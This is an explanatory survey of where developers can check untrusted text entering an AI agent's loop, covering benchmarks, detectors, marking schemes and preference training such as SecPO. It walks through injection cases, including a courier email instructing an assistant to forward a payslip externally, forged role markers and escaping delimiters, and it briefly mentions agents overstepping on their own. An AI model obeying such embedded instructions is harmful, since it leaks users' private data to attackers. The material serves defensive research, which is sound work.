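# Where to check untrusted content that reaches an AI agent during a task

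## How outside text reaches an agent during a task

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks for a user. While it works, it reads emails, web pages, files and messages from other agents, and much of this text was written by people other than the user. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent is likely to open, and the agent may then act on them as if they came from the user.

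The defences developers have built differ mainly in where they sit in the agent's working cycle. Developers can filter text when it arrives, train the model to ignore instructions inside it, or keep it away from the model that plans. They can also track where each piece of data came from, or check the agent's actions instead of the text.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's message. The prompt becomes a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), and the model generates more tokens in reply. If the reply includes a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the tool return (the text or data the tool produces) to the prompt and queries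 the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user without calling a tool. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

For example, an assistant might have three tools, for reading the mailbox, reading the calendar and sending email. The user asks it to summarise today's email and answer the meeting request. Three messages have come in: a colleague's request to meet on Thursday, a payslip from the payroll office, and what looks like a courier's delivery notice. The notice contains an instruction, below the tracking number, for any assistant that handles this mailbox to forward the payroll message to an outside address. This instruction is the payload, the part of the text that states what the attacker wants done.

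An ordinary run takes four passes through the loop:

1. The prompt holds the developer's instructions, the three tool descriptions and the user's request. The model calls the mailbox tool.
2. The harness appends all three emails. The model calls the calendar tool.
3. The harness appends the calendar. The model calls the sending tool with a reply to the colleague.
4. The harness appends a confirmation. The model writes the summary and stops.

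If the attack works, the model makes one extra tool call at some point after the first pass, sending the payslip to the outside address. The attack needs only the tools that the user's request already requires.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the model has before it the history

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A$ the actions so far and $O$ the observations, which here means tool returns. The model draws its next action from a distribution that depends on all of this, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The tool calls in $A_t$ produce $O_t$, which joins the history for the next step. The attacker changes only some of the observations, but every later action depends on them. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, because this lets the server reuse earlier computation.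 A side effect is that the courier's line, once in, stays in front of the model until the conversation ends or the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how developers usually mark who wrote each message. A template joins all messages into one token sequence and puts special marker tokens between the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool returns. Only these markers separate the messages, and the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, processes the whole sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes probes that measure which speaker a model internally assigns to a piece of text. When the text's style and its marker pointed to different speakers, style had more influence than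 the marker. A model can therefore internally assign a line in an email to the user if it reads like a user's request.

### The entry points

An entry point is a route by which text reaches the model. The assistant in the example has at least three, and a larger system usually has all six of these:

- **The user turn**, meaning whatever the user types or pastes.
- **A retrieved document**, which a search over files or web pages brings in.
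- **A tool return**, such as the three emails.
- **A tool description**, which tells the model what a tool does and how to call it. It sits in the prompt from the start, and an outside supplier may have written it.
- **Memory**, meaning notes that the agent saved in an earlier session.
- **Another agent's message**, when several agents divide the work.

The survey *SoK* (2026) sorts attacks on agents by stage in much the same way. The route by which text reaches an agent can matter as much as its wording. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) moved the same payload from a tool return to a tool description, and the safer model became the less safe one in 35 of 78 pairs.

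Prompt injection is direct when the attacker controls the user turn, typically to override the developer's instructions. It is indirect when the user's request is harmless and the attacker controls something the agent reads while carrying it out. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) distinguishes a further case, in which the user's request is harmless but the agent's memory already contains the attacker's text when the session begins.

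Indirect prompt injection got its name from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails, anyone who can write one can send text to the model, and they compared processing that text to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on mock applications with prepared content and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. In one, an email assistant built on GPT-4 read a malicious message, looked up the user's address book and sent the message on to the contacts. In another, the model saved part of the attack in its notes, and after a reset it came under the attacker's control again when the user asked it to read them. Bing Chat followed instructions hidden from visitors in a web page's source code.

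Greshake and colleagues also listed a route that blurs the distinction. An attacker's website can insert a payload into text that a visitor copies and pastes into the chat. The payload then arrives in the user turn, even though the user is honest.

### The usual threat model

A threat model states who the attacker is and what they can do. Most work on indirect injection assumes that the user is honest and that nobody has tampered with the model or the harness. The attacker can write to at least one place the agent will read, but cannot change the user's prompt, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, accordingly draw the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats documents, web pages, tool results, emails, other agents' outputs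 and saved memory as untrusted. It assumes the user's direct input can be trusted, with the caveat that this assumption can be wrong. Tool descriptions are harder to classify because they appear alongside the developer's instructions in the prompt but may come from the tool's supplier.

Researchers agree less about what the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know which defence is running or what the user will ask, but who can try many versions of a payload and count the successes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* assumes an adaptive attacker, who knows the deployed defence and optimises against it. The same paper observes that disputes about whether a defence works are often disputes about the threat model. For example, the courier's line might fail as a single stock email but succeed if the attacker can try fifty variants and use the best one.

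He and colleagues also exclude two cases from their defence, which limits how far results of this kind apply. The first is an attack that changes only what the agent writes, with no tool call, such as a courier email that makes the summary misleading. The second is full delegation. If the user had told the assistant to do whatever today's emails ask, the user would also have authorised the instruction in the courier's email.

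### Where a check could sit

| Point in the loop | What happens in the example | What a check could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The harness loads tool descriptions and saved notes | Inspect them for instructions |
| Before the agent opens the mailbox | The model has only trusted text to plan from | Fix the steps in advance: read mail, read calendar, reply to the colleague |
| When the mailbox tool returns | Three emails are about to enter the prompt | Delete, rewrite or mark the courier's line |
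| While the model reads | The request and the courier's line share one sequence | Nothing outside the model; the defence is training it to ignore instructions in tool returns |
| As data moves between steps | The payslip and the outside address become parts of a proposed email | Use labels recording the origin of each to stop them from going out together |
| Before a tool call runs | The model has proposed to forward the payslip | Compare the call with the request, then refuse it or ask the user |
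| When the agent saves a note or delegates work | The courier's line could travel on | Inspect the text before it is stored or sent |
| Before the user gets the answer | The summary is ready | Remove private data or suspicious links |

Existing systems cover different parts of this table. *DefenseComposer* (2026) sorts 13 defences by whether they act on model input, tool use or returned content. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) runs code before the model reads the prompt, before a tool call and after a tool returns. The process is a loop, so what a tool returns in one pass is part of the model's input in the next. A check on returned content examines the courier email by itself when it arrives, whereas a check on model input has to find it inside the whole prompt.

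"Input" can also refer to the user's request alone. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, an input guardrail checks that request and runs only for the first agent in a chain. The request in the example is harmless, so this kind of guardrail would let it through without checking the courier's line. For workflows in which one agent manages others, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

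Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent product that runs checks at several points. One detector scans tool returns before they enter the prompt and adds a warning if they look like an attack. A separate classifier is a runtime monitor, meaning software outside the model that allows or refuses tool calls. It reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tool returns, so a payload in a tool return cannot directly influence it. The classifier also runs when the agent hands work to another agent and when the results come back.

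### How AgentDojo tests a defence

Many comparisons of these checks use the same test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings, each with its own data and tools to read or change that data. A user task is a written request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

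| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The simulated data contains placeholders in spots where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the test software fills them with the attack text. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, which helped the designers put placeholders where the agent would look. The standard attack is a fixed message, written as if it were an important note from the user, with an instruction to do another task before the original one. After the run, ordinary code checks the data to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose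 code over a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

Later versions are larger. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs in version 1.2.1, and all the growth is in Workspace, which now has 560. Workspace therefore counts for more in any average weighted by number of pairs. In *Kairos* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent running the older model GPT-4.1 succeeded 88.6% of the time in Slack and 35.0% in Workspace. The unweighted mean of the four suites was 47.0%, but weighting the suites by their number of pairs in version 1.2.1 would give about 40%.

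### The three measures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and AgentDojo measures it both with and without an attack present. Attack success rate and utility under attack need not add up to 100%, because an agent can answer the meeting request and also forward the payslip, or do neither.

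An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of utility. In the *Kairos* experiments, adding an injection detector to the GPT-4.1 agent cut attack success from 47.0% to 9.5%, but it also cut utility without an attack from 82.7% to 40.1%. A guard can reduce attack success with little loss of utility. In *CT0* (2026), an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks against it succeeded. With one guard model, 4 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 13 tasks. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and it completed 22 tasks.

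False-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags as attacks. Lowering it usually means missing more attacks. Anthropic found a similar tradeoff with its action classifier, which looks for dangerous actions rather than attacks. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by staff. Adding a slower second stage cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 cases, in which an agent overstepped on its own initiative with no attacker involved.

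Small false-alarm rates also add up over a task. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless tool returns and a task involves twenty of them, about a third of tasks will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. How much these false alarms reduce utility depends on how the system responds to a flag. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested stops the agent as soon as it flags anything, and they found that its false alarms reduced utility significantly. Claude Code's classifier blocks only the flagged call, gives the reason and lets the agent try another approach.

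AgentDojo's fixed attacks now rarely succeed against some recent models. *GRAD* (2026) reports one success in 70 attacks on an undefended DeepSeek Flash agent, although the payload reached the model every time. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models with no defence each resisted all 20 banking attacks. A defence tested on such a model can hardly show a benefit, because so few attacks succeed without it. A low success rate for fixed attacks also doesn't carry over to an attacker who rewrites the payload. One detector that Ma and colleagues tested on GPT-4o-mini blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the rewritten ones.

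## The case for marking and filtering text as it arrives

A check on arrival can mark a tool return, delete part of it or stop the task before the model reads any of it. Developers can add such a check without retraining the model or redesigning the agent, even when they use a closed model through a supplier's interface. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls a detector the cheapest defence to deploy for this reason. Meta uses one in production as part of the guardrail system that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe in *LlamaFirewall*.

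The stronger argument is that text stays in the prompt once it enters, so any later check has to deal with a model that the payload may already have influenced. If a filter deletes the courier's line on arrival, the line never reaches the model. This also prevents harm that involves no tool call, such as a misleading summary, which a check on actions would miss. The rest of the email still gets through, so the agent can finish the user's task.

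### Marking the text

Spotlighting changes the appearance of untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three forms. In each, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Suppose the courier's instruction begins "Forward the payroll message":

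| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `Forward the payroll message` |
| Delimiting | `<<Forward the payroll message>>` |
| Datamarking | `Forward^the^payroll^message` |
| Encoding (base64) | `Rm9yd2FyZCB0aGUgcGF5cm9sbCBtZXNzYWdl` |

Delimiting puts symbols at the start and end of the untrusted text, which in practice would be the whole email. Datamarking marks the text throughout by replacing every space with a chosen character. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model then decodes it while working.

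Hines and colleagues tested the three forms on OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the model's instructions and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. Without marking, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in roughly 50% to 60% of summarisation attempts. Delimiting cut this rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the success rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

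Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced them sharply because the model made mistakes in decoding, but GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can write the closing one into the email, so that the text after it falls outside the marked area.

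Fixed datamarking has a similar weakness, because a payload without spaces receives no marks. Hines and colleagues proposed inserting the marks at random positions and drawing a new marker for each query. If the marker has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, an attacker guesses it with probability $1/N^k$. For five characters from a set of twenty, the probability is one in 3.2 million. A secret marker stops the attacker from forging the boundary, but the model can still read and follow the injected instruction.

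Hines and colleagues had no clear explanation for why marking works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers one based on tests of Google's models, in which software inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The markers worked mainly by changing how the attack's trigger phrases broke up into tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them. If so, the effect depends partly on the attack's wording, not only on whether the model can identify the text's source.

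More recent tests of delimiting found much smaller gains. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) ran AgentDojo's fixed "important message" attack against three open models. Delimiting lowered the attack success rate from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b, from 22.2% to 13.2% on Llama 3.1 70B, and from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3-32B.

### How a detector learns what an attack looks like

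Unlike marking, which treats every email alike, a detector has to decide which emails contain an attack. It is usually a small language model trained to sort text into two classes. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a page for developers, describes a detector in two sizes, 86M and 22M parameters. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks to label text as benign or malicious. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel. Meta also recommends further training on text from the application.

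The training details of PIGuard, another detector, are public. Li and Liu (2024), who first called it *InjecGuard*, trained DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks, mostly from 20 public datasets. Those datasets contained few attacks in some formats that attackers often use, such as spreadsheet files, so Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more across 17 formats.

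A detector trained this way can learn to react to single words. "Ignore" appears in many attacks, but it also appears in harmless text, such as a colleague's request to ignore an earlier email. To find such words, Li and Liu ran the trained detector on each token in the model's vocabulary separately. No single token is an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens, added the texts to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

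They also built a test, NotInject, to measure the problem. They ranked words by frequency in attack data and in harmless data, kept those that ranked much higher in the attacks, and had a model and three human reviewers discard irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of the remaining words.

| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught on other tests |
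|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a general safety model) | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first version of Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack but also flagged nearly every harmless sentence. PIGuard better balanced catching attacks with letting harmless text through, and at roughly 15 milliseconds per text it was about 500 times faster than asking GPT-4o.

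Retraining on suspicious words doesn't fully solve the problem of false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on text like its training data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The detector also flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related topics from public sources. Adding harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most of the false alarms on the public texts remained. Shire and Kim chose these texts to be difficult, so the figure does not estimate the rate of false alarms on ordinary email.

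### Detectors on real tool returns

A tool return often looks different from the prose in these tests. It may be a list of records or a single line confirming that something worked. Liu collected such text by running the tool calls that solve each AgentDojo task, without a language model or any attacks, so the 339 resulting tool returns were all harmless. He did the same with τ-bench, a test environment for customer-service agents. He then planted attacks in both sets, using AgentDojo's built-in attacks for the first and putting the payload in product names, which a marketplace seller could write, for the second.

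The table below shows false alarms at each detector's default setting. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's harmless returns. To measure the attacks caught, Liu adjusted each detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo returns flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
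| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The harmless texts that PIGuard flagged included a banking tool's message, "Password updated.", which it gave the highest possible attack score. Yet at the same 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs.

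Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool returns containing one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched its training data for exact copies of the benchmarks' attack text and found none.

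This favors filtering, because developers can collect their own agent's tool returns and choose or train a detector for that data. However, Liu's detection figures are upper bounds, since all the attacks were fixed in advance. Most detectors also missed payloads that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. On BIPIA, every detector except PIGuard caught fewer than 40% of these.

### Using a general model as the filter

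A developer can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose model to find the attack. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, did this in three steps:

1. A guard model reads the tool return and reports whether it contains an injected instruction.
2. If it does, the guard model copies out the injected text.
3. Ordinary code finds that text in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.

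The agent then continues with the remaining text. In the example, it would receive the courier's notice, including the tracking number, but not the instruction to forward the payslip.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and guard, the guard flagged 0.56% of harmless tool returns and missed 0.13% of those containing an attack. Attack success fell from 54.5% to zero, even though Shi and colleagues counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four fixed attacks succeeded. Utility under attack rose from 64.3% to 72.0%, because the agent could return to the user's task once the payload was gone. GPT-4.1 could therefore recognise nearly all of the attacks when that was its only job, even though attackers achieved more than half of their goals against it as an unguarded agent.

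The size of the guard model mattered a great deal. The very small Qwen3-0.6B flagged 62.6% of harmless returns when it answered directly and missed 75.7% of attacks when it reasoned first. Qwen3-32B came close to GPT-4.1. Liu found a similar pattern when he gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request and a tool return. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best small detectors did. So an accurate general-purpose filter may need a large model to read every tool return, which adds cost and delay to each pass through the loop.

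### How false alarms add up

On long tasks, even a false-alarm rate of 1% is a problem. If an agent reads 200 harmless tool returns and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

About 87% of such tasks would have at least one false alarm, and the average task would have two. To keep that share below 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one return in 3,900. Shi and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.56% for GPT-4.1, which would affect about two thirds of these tasks, and 0.07% for GPT-4o, which would affect about 13%.

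Errors are rarely independent in practice. A detector that flags one password confirmation will probably flag the next, so false alarms tend to cluster in certain tasks. As a rough comparison from Liu's data, AgentDojo tasks involve 3.5 tool returns on average, so independent errors at PIGuard's rate would stop about 70% of tasks. The replay stopped 59.8%, though part of that gap comes from some tasks being longer than others.

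Another problem is that real attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 95% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless documents. The share of its alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094.$$

Out of a million documents, 100 contain an attack, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless documents, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Catching the other five attacks would barely change that share. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to almost half.

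*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same effect in detectors that examine records of an agent's run. One detector ranked an attacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs contained an attack and the detector was set to catch about 80% of those attacks, it still gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

If a person has to review each alarm, that person may soon start approving everything without looking. With a filter like PromptArmor, a false alarm only deletes a passage, although that passage may be the one the user needed.

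### Passing on only the data the next step needs

Tool-result parsing filters a tool's output without having to recognize attacks. Yu and colleagues, who proposed it in January 2026, observed that tools often return much more than the agent needs and that the useful part usually has a predictable format. Before a tool call, their first module, ParseData, prompts the model to specify the expected data, its format and any limits on its values. After the call, the model extracts those values from the result, and ParseData passes only them to the agent.

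In the example, the agent checks the calendar to answer a meeting request for Thursday. It needs only the start and end times of that day's events, so ParseData would drop the event descriptions, along with any instruction hidden in them. The emails are harder to filter because the agent needs their full text to write the user's summary, and extraction may let the courier's line through.

For long text of this kind, Yu and colleagues added a second module, CheckTool, which shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, CheckTool either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call. A dormant instruction, which tells the agent to act only when a condition is met later, could pass because it triggers no tool call during the check.

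Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open models and three fixed attacks, and compared them with four existing defences. The next table shows the results for ParseData followed by CheckTool. The attack success rates are for the "important message" attack, the strongest of the three.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules | Utility without attack, no defence | Utility without attack, both modules |
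|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

Hardly any attacks succeeded, but on Qwen3-32B the agent also completed only slightly more than half as many ordinary tasks as before. Much of this loss came from CheckTool, which sometimes removed normal data that it misclassified as a trigger. When Yu and colleagues used ParseData alone on Qwen3-32B, with the whole conversation as input, utility without an attack was 72.2% and 1.2% of attacks succeeded. Tool Filter, an existing defence in which a model selects the tools a task needs in advance, had the same utility, but 7.9% of attacks succeeded. For a capable model, using ParseData alone looks like the better trade-off, although it adds two model queries to each tool call.

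Extraction cannot verify that a value is true. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay a doctor. If an attacker's text lists an address the attacker controls as the doctor's, the value has the right format and the agent calls the tool the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised tool calls, so the low attack success rates above do not cover this case.

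### Judging text against the agent's purpose

Whether a text is suspicious can also depend on which agent is reading it. A security analyst's assistant may have good reason to study an email full of attack instructions, while a travel assistant has no reason to follow them. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) proposes giving the filter a description of the particular agent, called an Intent Profile. A model writes the profile once from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, policy takes precedence, then role, then configuration. The profile lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must refuse.

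A classifier then uses the profile to sort each interaction, including any tool returns, into one of four classes:

- **Benign**, if it fits the agent's purpose.
- **Out of scope**, if it does not fit but nobody is trying to misuse the agent.
- **Abusive**, if someone is deliberately trying to use the agent for something else.
- **Malicious**, if it has an explicit attack goal, such as stealing data.

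Copty and colleagues tested this on 887 generated samples covering 35 agents. The classifier's average F1 over the four classes was 43% when it saw only the interaction, 45% when it also saw the raw policies and configuration, and 79% when it saw the profile instead of those documents. The largest gain was on out-of-scope requests, from 8% with the raw documents to 76% with the profile. For separating malicious samples from all others, the profile-based classifier scored 72% and PIGuard scored 36.8%.

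The evidence is weaker for indirect injection, since only 81 of the 887 samples were attacks that arrived through content such as a tool return. Copty and colleagues also used the profile to rewrite or block text before the agent read it, and compared this with DataFilter, an existing filter that uses only the agent's instructions and the incoming data. In simulated responses, the profile raised the average success rate from 78% to 85%, but both filters scored 66% on malicious samples.

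The mailbox assistant shows why a profile might add little there. Forwarding email is part of its job, so the courier's instruction fits its general purpose. The profile would help only if it also contained a narrower rule, such as a ban on sending payroll messages outside the company.

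## The case for training the model to ignore embedded instructions

A filter usually judges text without seeing the rest of the task. The agent's own model reads the courier's email alongside the developer's instructions, the user's request and the other two messages, as well as whatever arrives through the other entry points. If training can teach it to follow instructions only from the developer and the user, developers don't need a separate detector at each entry point. They also avoid the extra model calls a general-purpose filter makes and the risk that a filter deletes a passage the user needed.

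Like filtering, training can prevent harm that involves no suspicious tool call. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which the user asked an agent to diagnose a patient and the injected text contained a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The model they had trained gave the correct diagnosis.

### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system. Operating systems give programs different levels of privilege, which limits what an ordinary program can access. A model without such levels treats every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode, the most privileged level, whoever wrote it. The paper proposes ranking the sources of text and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict.

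In an agent, the ranking typically starts with the model provider's system rules, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's request and finally tool returns. The courier's email is a tool return, so its instruction ranks lowest. The 2024 work trained GPT-3.5 on three levels, using synthetic examples of conflicting instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily, so a tool return that overrides the provider's safety rules counts as worse than a violation lower in the ranking.

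Models also learn the ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much of this data consists of conversations with marked roles, in which the answers almost always follow the system instructions. A model trained on them learns to follow text in that role. Correct labels are therefore a security requirement, because a payload labeled with a privileged role gains that role's influence. The ChatInject attack exploits this by forging role markers inside a tool return.

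### A separate role for untrusted data

StruQ, an earlier defence by three of the researchers behind SecPO, gives untrusted data its own message type. In the example, the user's request would go into a user message and the three emails into a message with the role "input". The library that joins the messages prevents text in an email from ending the message that contains it. An attacker can still try to fool the model with text that looks like the end of the data, so the model also has to learn what the role means.

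StruQ trains the model to ignore embedded instructions by giving it prompts that contain injected instructions, with the answer to the user's request as the target. *SecAlign* (2024) also trains on the answer the model should avoid. It treats security as a preference between two answers to the same prompt, so it can use existing methods for training models on human preferences.

Meta-SecAlign, a later version of the recipe, builds its training pairs automatically:

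1. It takes an example with a request and some data from a general instruction dataset.
2. It picks another example at random and inserts that example's instruction at the start or end of the data.
3. It gives the undefended model the original example, without the injection, and stores the reply as the preferred answer.
4. It gives the undefended model the inserted instruction as an ordinary request and stores the reply as the rejected answer.

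SecPO builds its pairs the same way but with stronger attacks. In one pair, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers in a range. The data contains the range, followed by an instruction to produce an anagram of "fire" as a final validation step. The preferred answer is the program, and the rejected answer is the anagram.

The simplest way to train on such a pair is to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. However, training can always push the rejected answer's probability lower, so this objective has no natural stopping point. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead. Let $g(y)$ be the change that training has made to the log-probability of an answer $y$:

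$$g(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}) - \log p_0(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

DPO then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y^+) - g(y^-)]\big).$$

- $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the injected instruction.
- $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one.
- $p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to that prompt.
- $p_0$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training.
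- $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the model near that copy. Chen and colleagues used 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Once the gap is large, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and further changes barely reduce the loss, so the model stays fairly close to where it started.

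### What SecPO changes

Chen and colleagues published SecPO in autumn 2026 to fix two faults in Meta-SecAlign. One is that the DPO loss uses the original model as its reference point, even though that model obeys injected instructions and the loss compares the new model with it on prompts that contain them. Staying close to the original model makes sense when it is already good and needs only adjustment.

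An ideal model would answer an injected prompt as if the injection weren't there, and would answer a clean prompt exactly as the undefended model does. If $x$ is the clean prompt, combining the two requirements gives

$$p_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid \tilde{x}) = p_0(y \mid x).$$

Nobody has such a model, but the right-hand side is easy to compute, because the trainers made each injected prompt from a clean one. SecPO therefore keeps the form of the loss but gives the frozen copy the clean prompt:

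$$g_{\text{SecPO}}(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}) - \log p_0(y \mid x).$$

SecPO trains harder than DPO on injections that worked on the undefended model. Let $m = \beta\,[g(y^+) - g(y^-)]$, with each method using its own $g$. For a given pair, both losses push the model in the same direction, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose an injection shifted the undefended model's log-odds towards the rejected answer by 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, SecPO's $m$ is always 4 lower than DPO's for that pair. When DPO's $m$ reaches 4, its $\sigma(-m)$ has shrunk to about 0.018. SecPO's $m$ is then 0 and its $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5, about 28 times as large. The two losses train equally hard on an injection that had no effect on the undefended model's preference.

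The other fault is that Meta-SecAlign trains only on fixed attack templates, so the model learns to resist weak attacks. The standard remedy in image recognition is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and trains it on the most effective attacks. This had not worked well for prompt injection. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt, ARLAS, which gained only about 1% on AgentDojo even against fixed attacks. Training a dedicated attacker model alongside the defender takes a lot of compute, and searching for attack text with gradients is slow.

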